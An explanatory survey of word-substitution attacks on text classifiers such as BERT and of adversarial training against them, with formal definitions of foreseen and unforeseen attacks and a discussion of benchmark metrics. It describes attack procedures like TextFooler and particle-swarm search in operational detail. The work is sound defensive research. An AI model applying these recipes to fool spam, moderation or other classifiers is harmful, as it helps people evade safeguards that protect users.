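# Adversarial training of text classifiers against word-substitution attacks: foreseen and unforeseen attacks

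## How do word-substitution attacks and adversarial training work?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and fake-news detectors. The field's standard test case is the sentiment classifier, which labels a review positive or negative. A word-substitution attack searches for replacements of individual words that change the classifier's answer but are meant to preserve the text's meaning. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaced "perfect".

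Adversarial training is the usual defence. While training the classifier, the developer generates altered texts of this kind, or approximations of them, and teaches it to label them correctly. The developer has to decide in advance which alterations to cover, but an attacker can use others. An attack is called unforeseen if it can produce texts outside the range the training assumed, and foreseen otherwise. Most of the basic experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that developers adapt to a task with labelled examples. Its common version has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of 2026.

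### From words to a loss

A text $x = w_1 w_2 \dots w_L$ is a sequence of $L$ words. The classifier first maps each word to its word embedding, a list of numbers (often a few hundred) that represents the word. It then uses these embeddings to compute a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for every label $y$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters, and predicts the label with the highest probability.

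The loss measures how badly the classifier did on one text. It is usually $\ell_\theta(x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss over the training texts small.

An attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to make the loss large. This is fairly easy with images, because the attacker can compute the direction in which the loss rises fastest and shift every pixel slightly that way. With text, a small step away from the vector for "perfect" usually lands at a point that matches no word, so the attacker has to search by trying actual words.

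### The parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues split every attack into four parts. The goal defines what counts as success, usually getting the classifier to give any wrong label. The transformation generates possible replacements for a word, and the constraints rule out those that would damage grammar or meaning too much. The search method determines which words to change, in what order, and which of the remaining replacements to use. Their open-source library, also called TextAttack, rebuilds sixteen published attacks from interchangeable versions of these parts.

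The middle two parts fix which texts the attacker can reach. In the notation of *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), lightly adapted, let $\mathrm{Syn}(w)$ be the synonym set of a word, meaning the list of replacements allowed for it. The reachable texts are then

$$A(x) = \{\, w'_1 \dots w'_L \;:\; w'_i \in \mathrm{Syn}(w_i) \cup \{w_i\} \,\}.$$

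Constraints on the whole sentence shrink this set further. The threat model is the set of altered texts that an attacker is assumed to be able to produce from each input.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker can inspect the network and compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit texts, each counting as one query, and see either the probabilities or, in the most restrictive setting, only the predicted label.

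### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that most later work uses for comparison. *destroR* (2025), a study of Bangla classifiers, still treats TextFooler and another attack, BAE, as the standard baselines. TextFooler is a black-box attack that uses the classifier's output probabilities.

1. *Rank the words.* TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls: $I(w_i) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } w_i)$. If the deletion alone flips the answer, the score also includes the gain of the label that took over. Function words such as "the" drop off the list, since replacing them wrecks the grammar.
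2. *Propose neighbours.* For the top-ranked word, TextFooler fetches the 50 closest words in an embedding space built for synonyms, provided that their cosine similarity to the original (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) exceeds 0.7.
3. *Filter.* Candidates with a different part of speech go. The attack then inserts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the text before the swap, using Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Candidates that fall below a similarity threshold go too.
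4. *Replace greedily.* If any surviving candidate flips the answer, TextFooler takes the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it takes the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, keeps that change if it helps, and moves to the next word on the list.

One review in the paper reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." After TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", a recurrent network (an older design that processes text word by word) classified the review as positive instead of negative.

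Against a fine-tuned BERT on IMDB, a collection of film reviews averaging 215 words, the attack cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words. It used 1,134 queries per review. On MR, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, it cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. The ranking step accounts for much of this drop. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%.

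TextFooler's published description and its released program differ in ways that affect comparisons of results. According to comments in TextAttack's source code for the TextFooler recipe, the program uses a word-similarity threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.7, which admits looser synonyms. The same comments report that the original program mistakenly left out a division by π when computing an angle in the sentence check, so its nominal threshold of 0.5 amounts to about 0.84 on the intended scale. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defences, adopted 0.84 as its default.

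### Where the replacements come from

Ordinary word embeddings, such as the widely used GloVe vectors, are a poor source of synonyms because they are learned from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five GloVe neighbours nearest to "expensive". An attack using that list would turn complaints about prices into praise and then count the classifier's correct change of label as an error.

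Counter-fitting repairs the vectors after the fact. It takes lists of known synonym and antonym pairs and moves the vectors to minimise

$$k_1 \sum_{\text{antonyms } (u,w)} \max(0,\, 1 - d(u,w)) \;+\; k_2 \sum_{\text{synonyms } (u,w)} d(u,w) \;+\; k_3 \cdot \mathrm{VSP},$$

where $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity. The first sum pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles, and the second pulls synonyms together. The last term, for "vector space preservation", penalises words that used to be close neighbours for drifting apart, so that the rest of the space keeps its shape. With some 12,800 antonym pairs and 31,800 synonym pairs, the procedure takes under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms have gone, but "afford" is no synonym, and the new neighbours of "British" include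 "London" and "BBC". TextFooler's filters exist to catch words like these.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database compiled by people. PWWS can also replace a name with another name of the same type that is frequent in texts with other labels. In one IMDB review, changing "funny" to "laughable" moved a recurrent network from 97% positive to 75% negative. It is unclear whether "this movie was laughable as hell" still praises the film, and WordNet can't settle the question because it lists synonyms without regard to the sentence they appear in.

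WordNet also provides few substitutes. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) instead uses HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, or minimal units of meaning. Two words count as interchangeable if some sense of one has the same sememes as some sense of the other. On IMDB this yields an average of 13.9 substitutes per word, compared with 3.6 from WordNet and 3.4 from embeddings filtered with a language model. For "pie", WordNet gives no substitutes, the embeddings give "tart" and "cake" but also "shoemaker", and HowNet gives "cheese", "ham", "chocolate" and dozens more. Replacing "pie" with "ham" changes the meaning of a film review but will rarely change its sentiment.

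An attack is stronger when it has a longer list of substitute words to choose from. With the same greedy search, the success rate against BERT on SST-2, another set of film-review sentences, was 56.2% using substitutes from embeddings, 64.6% using WordNet and 74.8% using HowNet.

None of these lists depends on the sentence around the word. Masked language models such as BERT do use that sentence, because they are trained to predict hidden words from it. The BAE attack (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and takes BERT's 50 most likely predictions as candidates. The results read better. From "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler made "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE made "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". But a word that fits the gap may not preserve the meaning. In "the food was good", for example, BERT may well predict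 "bad" in place of "good". BAE relies on the sentence encoder to reject such cases. It also has modes that insert new words, which go beyond substitution.

The attack in *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the original word visible when it uses BERT to generate substitutes. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT would have no basis for ranking "cat" above "dog". With the word visible, the predictions stay closer to it. A single pass through BERT also produces candidates for every position. For sentiment tasks, the attack removes antonyms using a dictionary. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so for these words the attack combines predictions for the pieces and keeps the combinations that BERT scores as most plausible.

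The five attacks also differ in how they choose the words to change and in what they check.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Choice of words to change | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | Effect of deleting the word, then greedy | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity |
| PWWS | WordNet, plus names | Effect of blanking the word, weighted by the best available replacement, then greedy | None beyond the dictionary |
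| PSO (Zang and colleagues) | HowNet | Particle swarm search | Part of speech; at most 25% of words changed in the tests |
| BAE | BERT with the word hidden | Effect of deleting the word, then greedy | Part of speech, sentence similarity |
| BERT-Attack | BERT with the word visible | Effect of masking the word, then greedy | Antonym filter, cap on words changed, sentence similarity |

Reported accuracy under the same attack can differ between papers. Garg and Ramakrishnan measured 32.0% accuracy for BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, while Jin and colleagues measured 13.6%. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's comparison, BAE restricted to replacement was weaker than TextFooler, leaving accuracy at 46.0%. They suspect that words guessed by one BERT have little effect on another BERT that started from the same parameters.

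### Why nobody tries every combination

Suppose each of the $L$ words in a text has $K$ permitted replacements. Each position then has $K+1$ options, counting the original word, so the text has $(K+1)^L$ variants, including the original. Ten words with three replacements each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 variants, which an attacker could still check. A 20-word review with 50 replacements per word has about 10³⁴ variants, and an IMDB review of average length with only three per word has about 10¹²⁹. Limiting the number of changes still leaves many variants to check. The 20-word review has 142.5 million variants with exactly three changes.

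Greedy search needs roughly $K \times L$ queries plus $L$ for the ranking, or about a thousand for the 20-word review. TextFooler averaged only 166 queries on MR because its filters remove some candidates and the attack stops at the first success. Greedy search replaces each word at most once and never reconsiders, so it can miss a pair of changes that only work together. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the text is safe. Certified robustness, a proof that no substitution within a stated set can change the answer, requires quite different methods.

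*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) names two other families besides greedy search. Beam search keeps several partly altered texts at each step instead of one. Population-based search, which includes the particle swarm optimisation that PSO is named after, improves a whole collection of altered texts over many rounds. PSO uses 60 "particles", each a complete altered text. In every round, a particle may copy words from the best version it has reached so far and from the best version anywhere in the swarm. It may then undergo a further random change, which becomes less likely the more words already differ from the original. Using HowNet as the source of substitutes in both cases, Zang and colleagues raised their success rate against BERT on SST-2 from 74.8% to 91.2% by switching from greedy search to the swarm. Such attacks need more queries, and Li, Xu and colleagues left them out of their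 benchmark because they were slow and did poorly under a query limit.

Much of the novelty in recent attacks is in how they search for substitutions. GAversary, by Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, evolves altered texts with a genetic algorithm. It uses the surrounding words to pick replacements from counter-fitted vectors. In its best case, it cut accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. But GAversary also changed nearly twice as many words and imposed no part-of-speech or similarity constraint, so some of that advantage comes from a looser threat model. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, noticed that different attacks succeed on different texts. With access only to the predicted label, they search for a good sequence of three existing attacks, which are run one after another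 on the same text until one works. Their targets include Qwen2.5, a large language model, and smaller classifiers.

### Training on altered texts

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the texts as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst alteration of each text:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell_\theta(x', y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the loss on the most damaging text that the threat model allows for a review $x$ with correct label $y$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over the training data, and the outer minimum is taken over the model's parameters to make that average as small as possible. If the inner loss is low for a review, the classifier assigns high probability to the correct label for every text in $A(x)$, but not necessarily for texts outside it.

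The inner maximum requires the same search over those $(K+1)^L$ variants that the attacker faces, so the developer cannot solve it exactly either. One workaround, embedding-space training, is to perturb the embedding vectors instead of the words, which makes gradients available again. The other is to run an actual attack and train on the variants it finds, which replaces the true maximum with a lower bound.

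The simplest version of the second approach is adversarial data augmentation with a fixed set. It runs the attack once against a trained classifier, adds the altered texts to the training data under their original labels, and trains again. When Jin and colleagues did this with TextFooler on MR, accuracy under attack, the share of test texts still classified correctly after the attacker has tried to change each answer, rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Zang and colleagues added 692 altered sentences, equal to a tenth of the SST-2 training set, and their own attack's success rate against a recurrent network fell only 2.9 points from 93.8%. When they instead used 692 hand-picked sentences whose labels a human would still accept, it fell 4.3 points.

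Retraining on a few hundred or a few thousand adversarial examples should bring only small gains. The examples cover a tiny fraction of the possible word substitutions, and they reflect the weak points of the old classifier. The retrained classifier has its own weak points, which an attacker can search for.

Regenerating the examples addresses the second problem. In Morris and colleagues' training loop, the attack runs against the current state of the classifier, the altered texts replace the originals, and after a while the attack runs again. A small recurrent network trained this way on 3,000 SST-2 sentences went from 2.2% to 29.6% accuracy under TextFooler. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 77.3% to 61.9%, a large drop for a sentiment classifier. The gain under attack is larger than the one Jin and colleagues found, but they used a different network and a different amount of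 data, so the difference can't be attributed to regeneration alone.

Fixed sets were popular mainly because generating new adversarial examples takes so much computation. Image researchers create new examples for every mini-batch, the handful of inputs used for each parameter update. A text attack needs hundreds of queries per example, and the Universal Sentence Encoder alone can occupy up to 9 gigabytes of graphics memory. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) instead generates new examples before each epoch, or full pass through the training data, and alters only part of the data each time. Clean and altered texts count equally in the loss. The attack that generates the examples, A2T, is a simplified version of TextFooler. It ranks all words using a single gradient computation instead of deleting them one by one, and it uses a smaller sentence encoder. In the paper's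 timing, A2T took 5,988 seconds and TextFooler took 17,268.

The same experiments show that stored adversarial examples can lose most of their effect on a newly trained model. On IMDB, a BERT trained with A2T correctly classified 94% of stored TextFooler texts that had defeated an ordinarily trained BERT. But when TextFooler was run again on the new model, it still changed the answer on 66% of the reviews it attacked, compared with 85% for the ordinarily trained one.

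## What makes an attack foreseen or unforeseen?

There are two possible reasons why TextFooler changed the answers of an A2T-trained BERT on 66% of the IMDB reviews it attacked. A2T's rules may have allowed some of the successful texts, but its quick search missed them during training. Its rules may have excluded others, since the two attacks filter candidates with different sentence encoders. A longer search during training would help with the first problem but not the second. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives definitions that distinguish the two. The paper is about image classifiers, but its definitions don't require the inputs to be images.

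### The definitions

A threat model, in their sense, is a function $N$ that assigns to each input $x$ a set $N(x)$ of inputs that the attacker may submit in its place. The set always contains $x$ itself, since the attacker may leave the input alone. The risk of a classifier $f$ under $N$ is its average worst-case loss:

$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(f(x'), y).$$

Adversarial training is meant to minimise this risk. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the share of inputs for which $N(x)$ contains at least one version that the classifier gets wrong.

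Let $S$ be the source threat model, which the developer assumed in training, and $T$ the target threat model, which describes the attacker at test time. Dai and colleagues call the attacker foreseen if $T \subseteq S$, meaning that $T(x)$ lies inside $S(x)$ for almost every input $x$. They call the attacker unforeseen if $T$ strictly contains $S$, so the attacker can do everything assumed in training and more.

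Low risk on $S$ guarantees low risk on $T$ only for a foreseen attacker. For any review $x$, if every text in $T(x)$ is also in $S(x)$, the most damaging text in $T(x)$ can't do more damage than the most damaging text in $S(x)$. Averaging over reviews gives $L_T(f) \le L_S(f)$. A developer who gets the risk on $S$ below 5% therefore knows that it is below 5% for every foreseen attacker. For an unforeseen attacker, the inequality reverses to $L_T(f) \ge L_S(f)$, so the risk on $S$ is only a lower bound on the risk on $T$. An upper bound requires further assumptions about the classifier.

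An unforeseen attack does not always succeed. One of the image classifiers that Dai and colleagues trained classified 66.7% of images correctly when an attacker could make pixel changes of limited total size. Its accuracy was 66.5% when the attacker could either make those changes or recolour the image, but 0.8% when the attacker could either make those changes or warp the image slightly. Both attackers with the added option were unforeseen, and which one would do more damage cannot be predicted from the definition.

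### From neighbourhoods to synonym sets

For word substitution, $N(x)$ is the set $A(x)$ of sentences that the synonym sets allow, and *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) still uses this definition. If there are no further constraints, the attack is foreseen when each word's list under $T$ is contained in its list under $S$, which one can check without looking at any sentences.

The effect of a small difference between lists grows quickly with the length of the text. Suppose training allows three replacements per word and the attacker has the same three plus one more. In a 20-word review, $S$ then contains only $(4/5)^{20}$, or about 1.2%, of the variants the attacker can produce.

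An invented example shows what can happen in the remainder. A classifier adds up the scores of a review's words and subtracts 1 to get a total $s$, then labels the review positive if $s$ is above zero. In "A fantastic, moving film", "fantastic" scores 2.0, "moving" scores 0.8, and the other words score 0. The source threat model allows "marvelous" (1.9) in place of "fantastic". The target threat model also allows "wondrous" (−0.2). The loss is the hinge loss, which for a positive review is $\max(0, 1 - s)$, so it is zero when $s$ is at least 1.

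| Version of the review | Allowed under | Score | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fantastic, moving film | S and T | 2.0 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.8 | 0 |
| A marvelous, moving film | S and T | 1.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.7 | 0 |
| A wondrous, moving film | T only | −0.2 + 0.8 − 1 = −0.4 | 1.4 |

The worst score under $S$ is 1.7, so the worst-case loss is zero and adversarial training on this review changes nothing. Under $T$ the worst score is −0.4, so the loss rises to 1.4 and the classifier labels the review negative. A score like −0.2 for "wondrous" could easily arise by chance if the word occurs in only a few training reviews and most of them happen to be negative. Training on $S$ never puts the word into a positive review, so it never corrects the score. If the developer had trained on $T$, the loss of 1.4 would have raised the word's score, and an attacker limited to "marvelous" would have been foreseen.

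### When neither set contains the other

Now suppose the attacker's list includes "wondrous" but not "marvelous". The training covered a text that the attacker can't produce, and the attacker can produce a text that the training didn't cover. Neither $T$ nor $S$ contains the other, so neither definition applies.

When $S$ and $T$ partly overlap, the risk on $T$ can be higher or lower than the risk on $S$. An attacker who can use "wondrous" does more damage than anything in $S$ allows. If the list offered only "terrific", which scores 2.3, the attacker would do best to leave the review unchanged at 1.8, which is less harmful than the 1.7 that $S$ allows.

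This is normal in text, because attackers and defenders often get their synonyms from different sources. For "pie", a defender who trained with embeddings would have prepared for "shoemaker" but missed most of the foods that HowNet lists as substitutes, and a defender who trained with WordNet would have had no substitutes.

Some of the attacker's texts may lie inside $S$ and others outside it, and the worst-case loss under $T$ is the larger of the worst losses on these two parts. Low risk on $S$ limits the first loss but not the second. That is a good reason to call an attack unforeseen whenever it can produce texts outside $S$, whether or not it can also produce everything inside. This broader definition also covers an attack that only adds a synonym for "fantastic". The formal definition excludes that attack because it requires $T(x)$ to be larger than $S(x)$ for almost every input, and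 the extra synonym makes no difference to reviews that don't contain the word.

In their experiments, Dai and colleagues avoided partial overlap by letting the attacker choose between the training attack and a new one, as with the recoloured and warped images. This works because the union of two threat models always contains both. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) later dropped the requirement that one threat model contain the other and derived a bound on the difference in loss that holds for any pair of threat models.

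### How the attacker's set can differ

The source of the replacements probably matters most. *Searching for a Search Method* compared search algorithms on fixed sets of permitted texts. Against a BERT trained normally on Yelp reviews, the same greedy search succeeded on 33.7% of texts when the replacements came from counter-fitted embeddings, 54.3% when they came from WordNet and 91.9% when they came from HowNet. The filters also differed somewhat, so the source of the replacements does not explain the whole difference. Attacks such as BERT-Attack have no fixed list to compare, because the candidates for a word depend on the sentence around it.

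An attacker who draws substitutes from the same source as the defender may still use more of them. If the defender trained with the 8 nearest neighbours of each word and the attacker uses the 50 nearest, the attack is unforeseen because the attacker's list includes 42 words that the defender's did not. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, BERT's accuracy under attack fell as the lists grew, then levelled off at about 50 words.

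A limit on the number of changed words works in the same way. The threat model in *SAFER* (2020), a method for certified robustness, lets the altered text differ from the original in at most $R$ positions. A larger $R$ allows more texts and still includes all those allowed by a smaller one. Li and colleagues capped the changes at 30% of the words for news items (about 13 words in an average item of 44) and 10% for IMDB reviews (about 20 words in an average review of 208). They did so because most existing attacks had no cap and sometimes changed every word in a sentence. An attack that changes that many words is unforeseen for a classifier trained with a cap.

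Lowering a similarity threshold also enlarges the set. The released TextFooler program uses a looser word-similarity threshold than the published version, so a classifier trained on the published version would face an unforeseen attack from the program, other settings being equal. If the defender and the attacker measure similarity with different encoders, their thresholds cannot usefully be compared, because each encoder will accept some sentences that the other rejects. The two sets then overlap only partially.

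Some filters make it hard to define the set of texts an attack can produce. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) starts from a genetic attack that checks each replacement against the text as altered so far. One change can therefore permit or forbid another, and the same word can change several times. Jia and colleagues found that following links from neighbour to neighbour would connect 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". An attacker who can replace words repeatedly could in principle turn praise into condemnation through steps that each look harmless.

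The redefined attack makes all replacements relative to the original text and changes no word twice. A language model filtered out implausible sentences only in testing. Training covered every combination of neighbours, plausible or not, so the test attack was foreseen by construction, which is rare in this literature.

Finally, the attacker may use a different kind of edit. *Text-CRS* (2023), another certification method, also covers reordering, inserting and deleting words. A defender who trained only on substitutions has not trained on any text that needs these other edits. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) describes such mixed threat models as a list of edits with a maximum count for each. One example allows at most one replacement of "nice" by "enjoyable" or "pleasant" and at most one swap of two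 adjacent vowels. Applied to "This house is nice", it yields six sentences, including the original and "This huose is pleasant".

The example also shows a limit of training against several attacks one at a time. Synonyms alone cover three of the six sentences, and the vowel swap alone adds one more. Neither attack covers the two sentences that combine a new adjective with "huose". The gap is much larger when an attacker mixes synonym sources. Suppose two sources each offer three replacements per word, with none in common. An attacker who draws on both has about 36,000 times as many variants of a 20-word review as the two separate attacks have in total. Even a proof that a classifier withstands each source separately would not cover the mixtures.

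### A stronger search is a different matter

None of these differences concerns how well the attacker searches. On the same Yelp reviews, with the same embeddings and filters, replacing the greedy search with particle swarm optimisation raised the success rate from 33.7% to 47.2% and the average number of queries from 189 to 20,279. The additional failures were already in the set, but the greedy search had missed them. A larger query allowance or access to the classifier's gradients also exposes more failures in the same set.

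*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses "threat model" more broadly, to cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The function $N$ records only one capability, which inputs the attacker can submit. Keeping knowledge and query limits separate from $N$ makes it possible to tell whether an attacker succeeded by having more texts to choose from or by choosing better.

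*Searching for a Search Method* found that papers proposing a new search tended to change the permitted texts as well, so published comparisons often don't separate the effects of the two. The original programs for the genetic and particle swarm attacks can also produce texts outside the permitted set, because they combine pieces of altered texts without checking that the result still satisfies the constraints. The paper's benchmark added this check.

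The distinction matters for training because a foreseen attack can still succeed. The guarantee starts from low risk on $S$, but the developer sees only the loss on the altered texts that the training attack happened to find. Call this observed loss $\tilde L_S$, and let $\hat L_S$ be the true worst-case loss on the same training reviews. Then

$$L_T - \tilde L_S = \underbrace{(L_T - L_S)}_{\text{threat model}} + \underbrace{(L_S - \hat L_S)}_{\text{sample}} + \underbrace{(\hat L_S - \tilde L_S)}_{\text{search}}.$$

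The threat-model and sample terms come from Dai and colleagues, and the search term accounts for an imperfect attack during training. More training reviews should reduce the sample term, and a more thorough training attack reduces the search term, but neither changes which texts $S$ leaves out. For a foreseen attack, the threat-model term is zero or negative, but the search term can still be large enough to make the defense fail. Jia and colleagues describe an early case with misspellings, in which the developers could run only a fast attack during training and a slower search still fooled the finished models.

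Checking every permitted text avoids the search term. Zhang and colleagues call the result exhaustive accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the classifier is right on all of $N(x)$. It doesn't depend on any particular attack, but it is practical only when the sets are small. Minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as Jia and colleagues did, also avoids the search term and gives a guarantee over $S$.

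Checking whether a single text belongs to $S$ is much easier. With fixed synonym lists, it takes one pass over the words. A developer can therefore sort successful attacks into those that the training should have prevented and those it never covered. Sorting the 66% of reviews on which TextFooler beat A2T in this way would show how many failures fall into each group, though the check would also have to include A2T's sentence filter.

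Whether an attack is foreseen also determines what its success proves. If a defence claims robustness over $S$, a wrong answer on a text inside $S$ contradicts the claim. Carlini and colleagues hold that success outside the stated threat model is useful to know about because it shows that the defence may be of limited use in practice, but they do not count it as breaking the defence.

### The older meaning of "unforeseen"

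Dai and colleagues trace the term to Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), who defined it more loosely in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* as an attack that the designer of the defence did not know about and that leaves the true label unchanged. Kang and colleagues complained that researchers mostly tested image classifiers on the kinds of attack used in training. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, has six other attacks, including simulated fog and snow, and they asked developers to keep all six for testing. On this view, whether an attack is unforeseen depends on how the defence was developed, and deciding this does not require comparing two sets of images.

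Much later work kept this meaning. In the 2025 paper, Dai and colleagues describe unforeseen attacks as those not used to design the defence. Casper, Schulze and colleagues applied the idea to text in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024). They trained a classifier to recognise descriptions of people being injured, perturbing only the vectors inside the network during training, and then tested it on adversarial texts that people had written. Here $S$ consists of vectors and $T$ of texts, so we can't tell whether one contains the other by comparing word lists.

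*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) calls attacks "unseen" if a BERT-based spam filter was not trained on them. The filter was trained on one attack, which inserts characters, and compared with a BERT model trained on the full range of attacks. It came within 2.3 points of that model on five unseen attacks of the same class as its training attack, but was 19.8 points behind on homoglyphs, which are characters that look like ordinary letters but have different codes. A weakness of the term "unseen" is that it doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

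The two meanings can put the same test in different categories. Perceptual adversarial training, an image defence from 2021, trains on a broad range of changes that people would barely notice. Its developers tested it on several other attacks and called them unforeseen because the training had not used them. Dai and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the training threat model contained a large portion of what those attacks could do. By the formal definition, much of the test was therefore close to foreseen. An attack of a familiar type can also be unforeseen by the formal definition if it can produce images outside $S$. Dai and colleagues trained one classifier on an attack that could shift each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, and it reached 47.5% accuracy under that attack. When the limit rose to 12 steps, which allowed images outside $S$, accuracy fell to 28.1%.

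An attack that the developer left out of training is better called "held-out" than "unforeseen". For word substitution, some held-out attacks can produce texts outside $S$ and others cannot, and the same is true of attacks used in training.

| Attack used in the test | Held out of training? | Texts outside S? |
|---|---|---|
| The training attack, run again on the finished classifier | No | No |
| A slower search with the same synonym sets and filters | Yes | No |
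| The training attack with a lower similarity threshold | No | Yes |
| An attack with a different synonym source | Yes | Usually |

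## How is robustness tested in each case?

To test a trained classifier against either foreseen or unforeseen attacks, researchers run an attack on a sample of texts and count how many the classifier still gets right. The two cases differ in how the test attack relates to the training, which determines what a good score means. The score depends on how many changes and queries the tester allows, and on whether the attack's search works properly against that classifier.

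### The four measures

Li and colleagues report four numbers for each defence. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still labels correctly after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attacker changed the classifier's answer. Attackers normally skip texts that the classifier already gets wrong. The query count is the average number of times the attacker submits a text to the classifier.

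Suppose that two sentiment classifiers face the same 1,000 reviews and the same attack. The figures are invented.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews correct before the attack | 940 | 900 |
| Answers the attacker changes | 752 | 540 |
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack | 18.8% | 36% |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 60% |
| Average queries per attacked review | 320 | 390 |

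The first three percentages are linked. If the attacker skips the texts that were already wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate can rank two classifiers differently. Li and colleagues tested two defences, ASCC and DNE, on the news dataset AG News. TextFooler succeeded slightly less often against ASCC (69.6%) than against DNE (69.8%), yet ASCC also had lower accuracy under attack (28.2% versus 28.7%) because its clean accuracy was lower. The difference is tiny here, but it would matter for a defence that gave up many points of clean accuracy, since attack success rate counts only the texts a classifier labels correctly before the attack.

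The query count partly repeats the other measures. In the invented example, a successful attack takes 250 queries on average and a failed one 600, against either classifier. The average over all attacks still rises from 320 for the first classifier to 390 for the second, because more attacks on the second fail. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, define the count as the queries needed for success, which would give 250 for both classifiers.

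Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on exhaustive accuracy, since a text counts as safe if the search doesn't find a damaging version. It also has sampling error, which is up to 3 percentage points either way at 95% confidence for Li and colleagues, who attacked 1,000 random texts per dataset. Wang and Lin argue for using whole test sets instead. This is good advice for large test sets, but their MR test set has only 1,066 sentences, so using all of it adds almost no precision.

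### Limits on the attacker

An attacker who may change anything can turn a positive review into a negative one, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Li and colleagues therefore hold every attack in their benchmark to four limits:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder.
- Each word has at most 50 possible replacements.
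- The attacker may change at most 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in an IMDB review.
- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words in the text.

The first three limits determine which texts the attacker can submit, so they belong to the target threat model. The query cap restricts only the attacker's search among those texts.

Li and colleagues set the second and third limits by running five attacks on an ordinary BERT and loosening one limit at a time until accuracy had almost stopped falling. Attacks within these limits are therefore close to full strength, at least against an undefended model. They capped the changed words partly because they considered it too difficult to resist an attack that may replace every word. None of the limits guarantees that the text keeps its meaning.

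The query cap comes to 2,200 for an average news item and 10,400 for an average IMDB review. Against an undefended BERT, TextFooler averaged only 317 and 488 queries, respectively. The cap is therefore well above what greedy attacks usually need and mainly restricts searches that use more queries, such as the particle swarm search that averaged over 20,000 per text on Yelp in an earlier comparison. A good score on this benchmark is evidence of robustness to greedy search, but much weaker evidence of robustness to an attacker who can make more queries.

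The limits placed on attacks vary a great deal between papers. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* gives its own attack, A2T, at most 20 candidate replacements per word, a 10% cap on changed words and strict similarity thresholds. Against an ordinarily trained BERT on IMDB, A2T succeeded on 42.9% of reviews and TextFooler on 85.0%. Every test attack therefore needs its own baseline from an undefended classifier, because reducing the success rate to 40% would be a large improvement against TextFooler but almost none against A2T.

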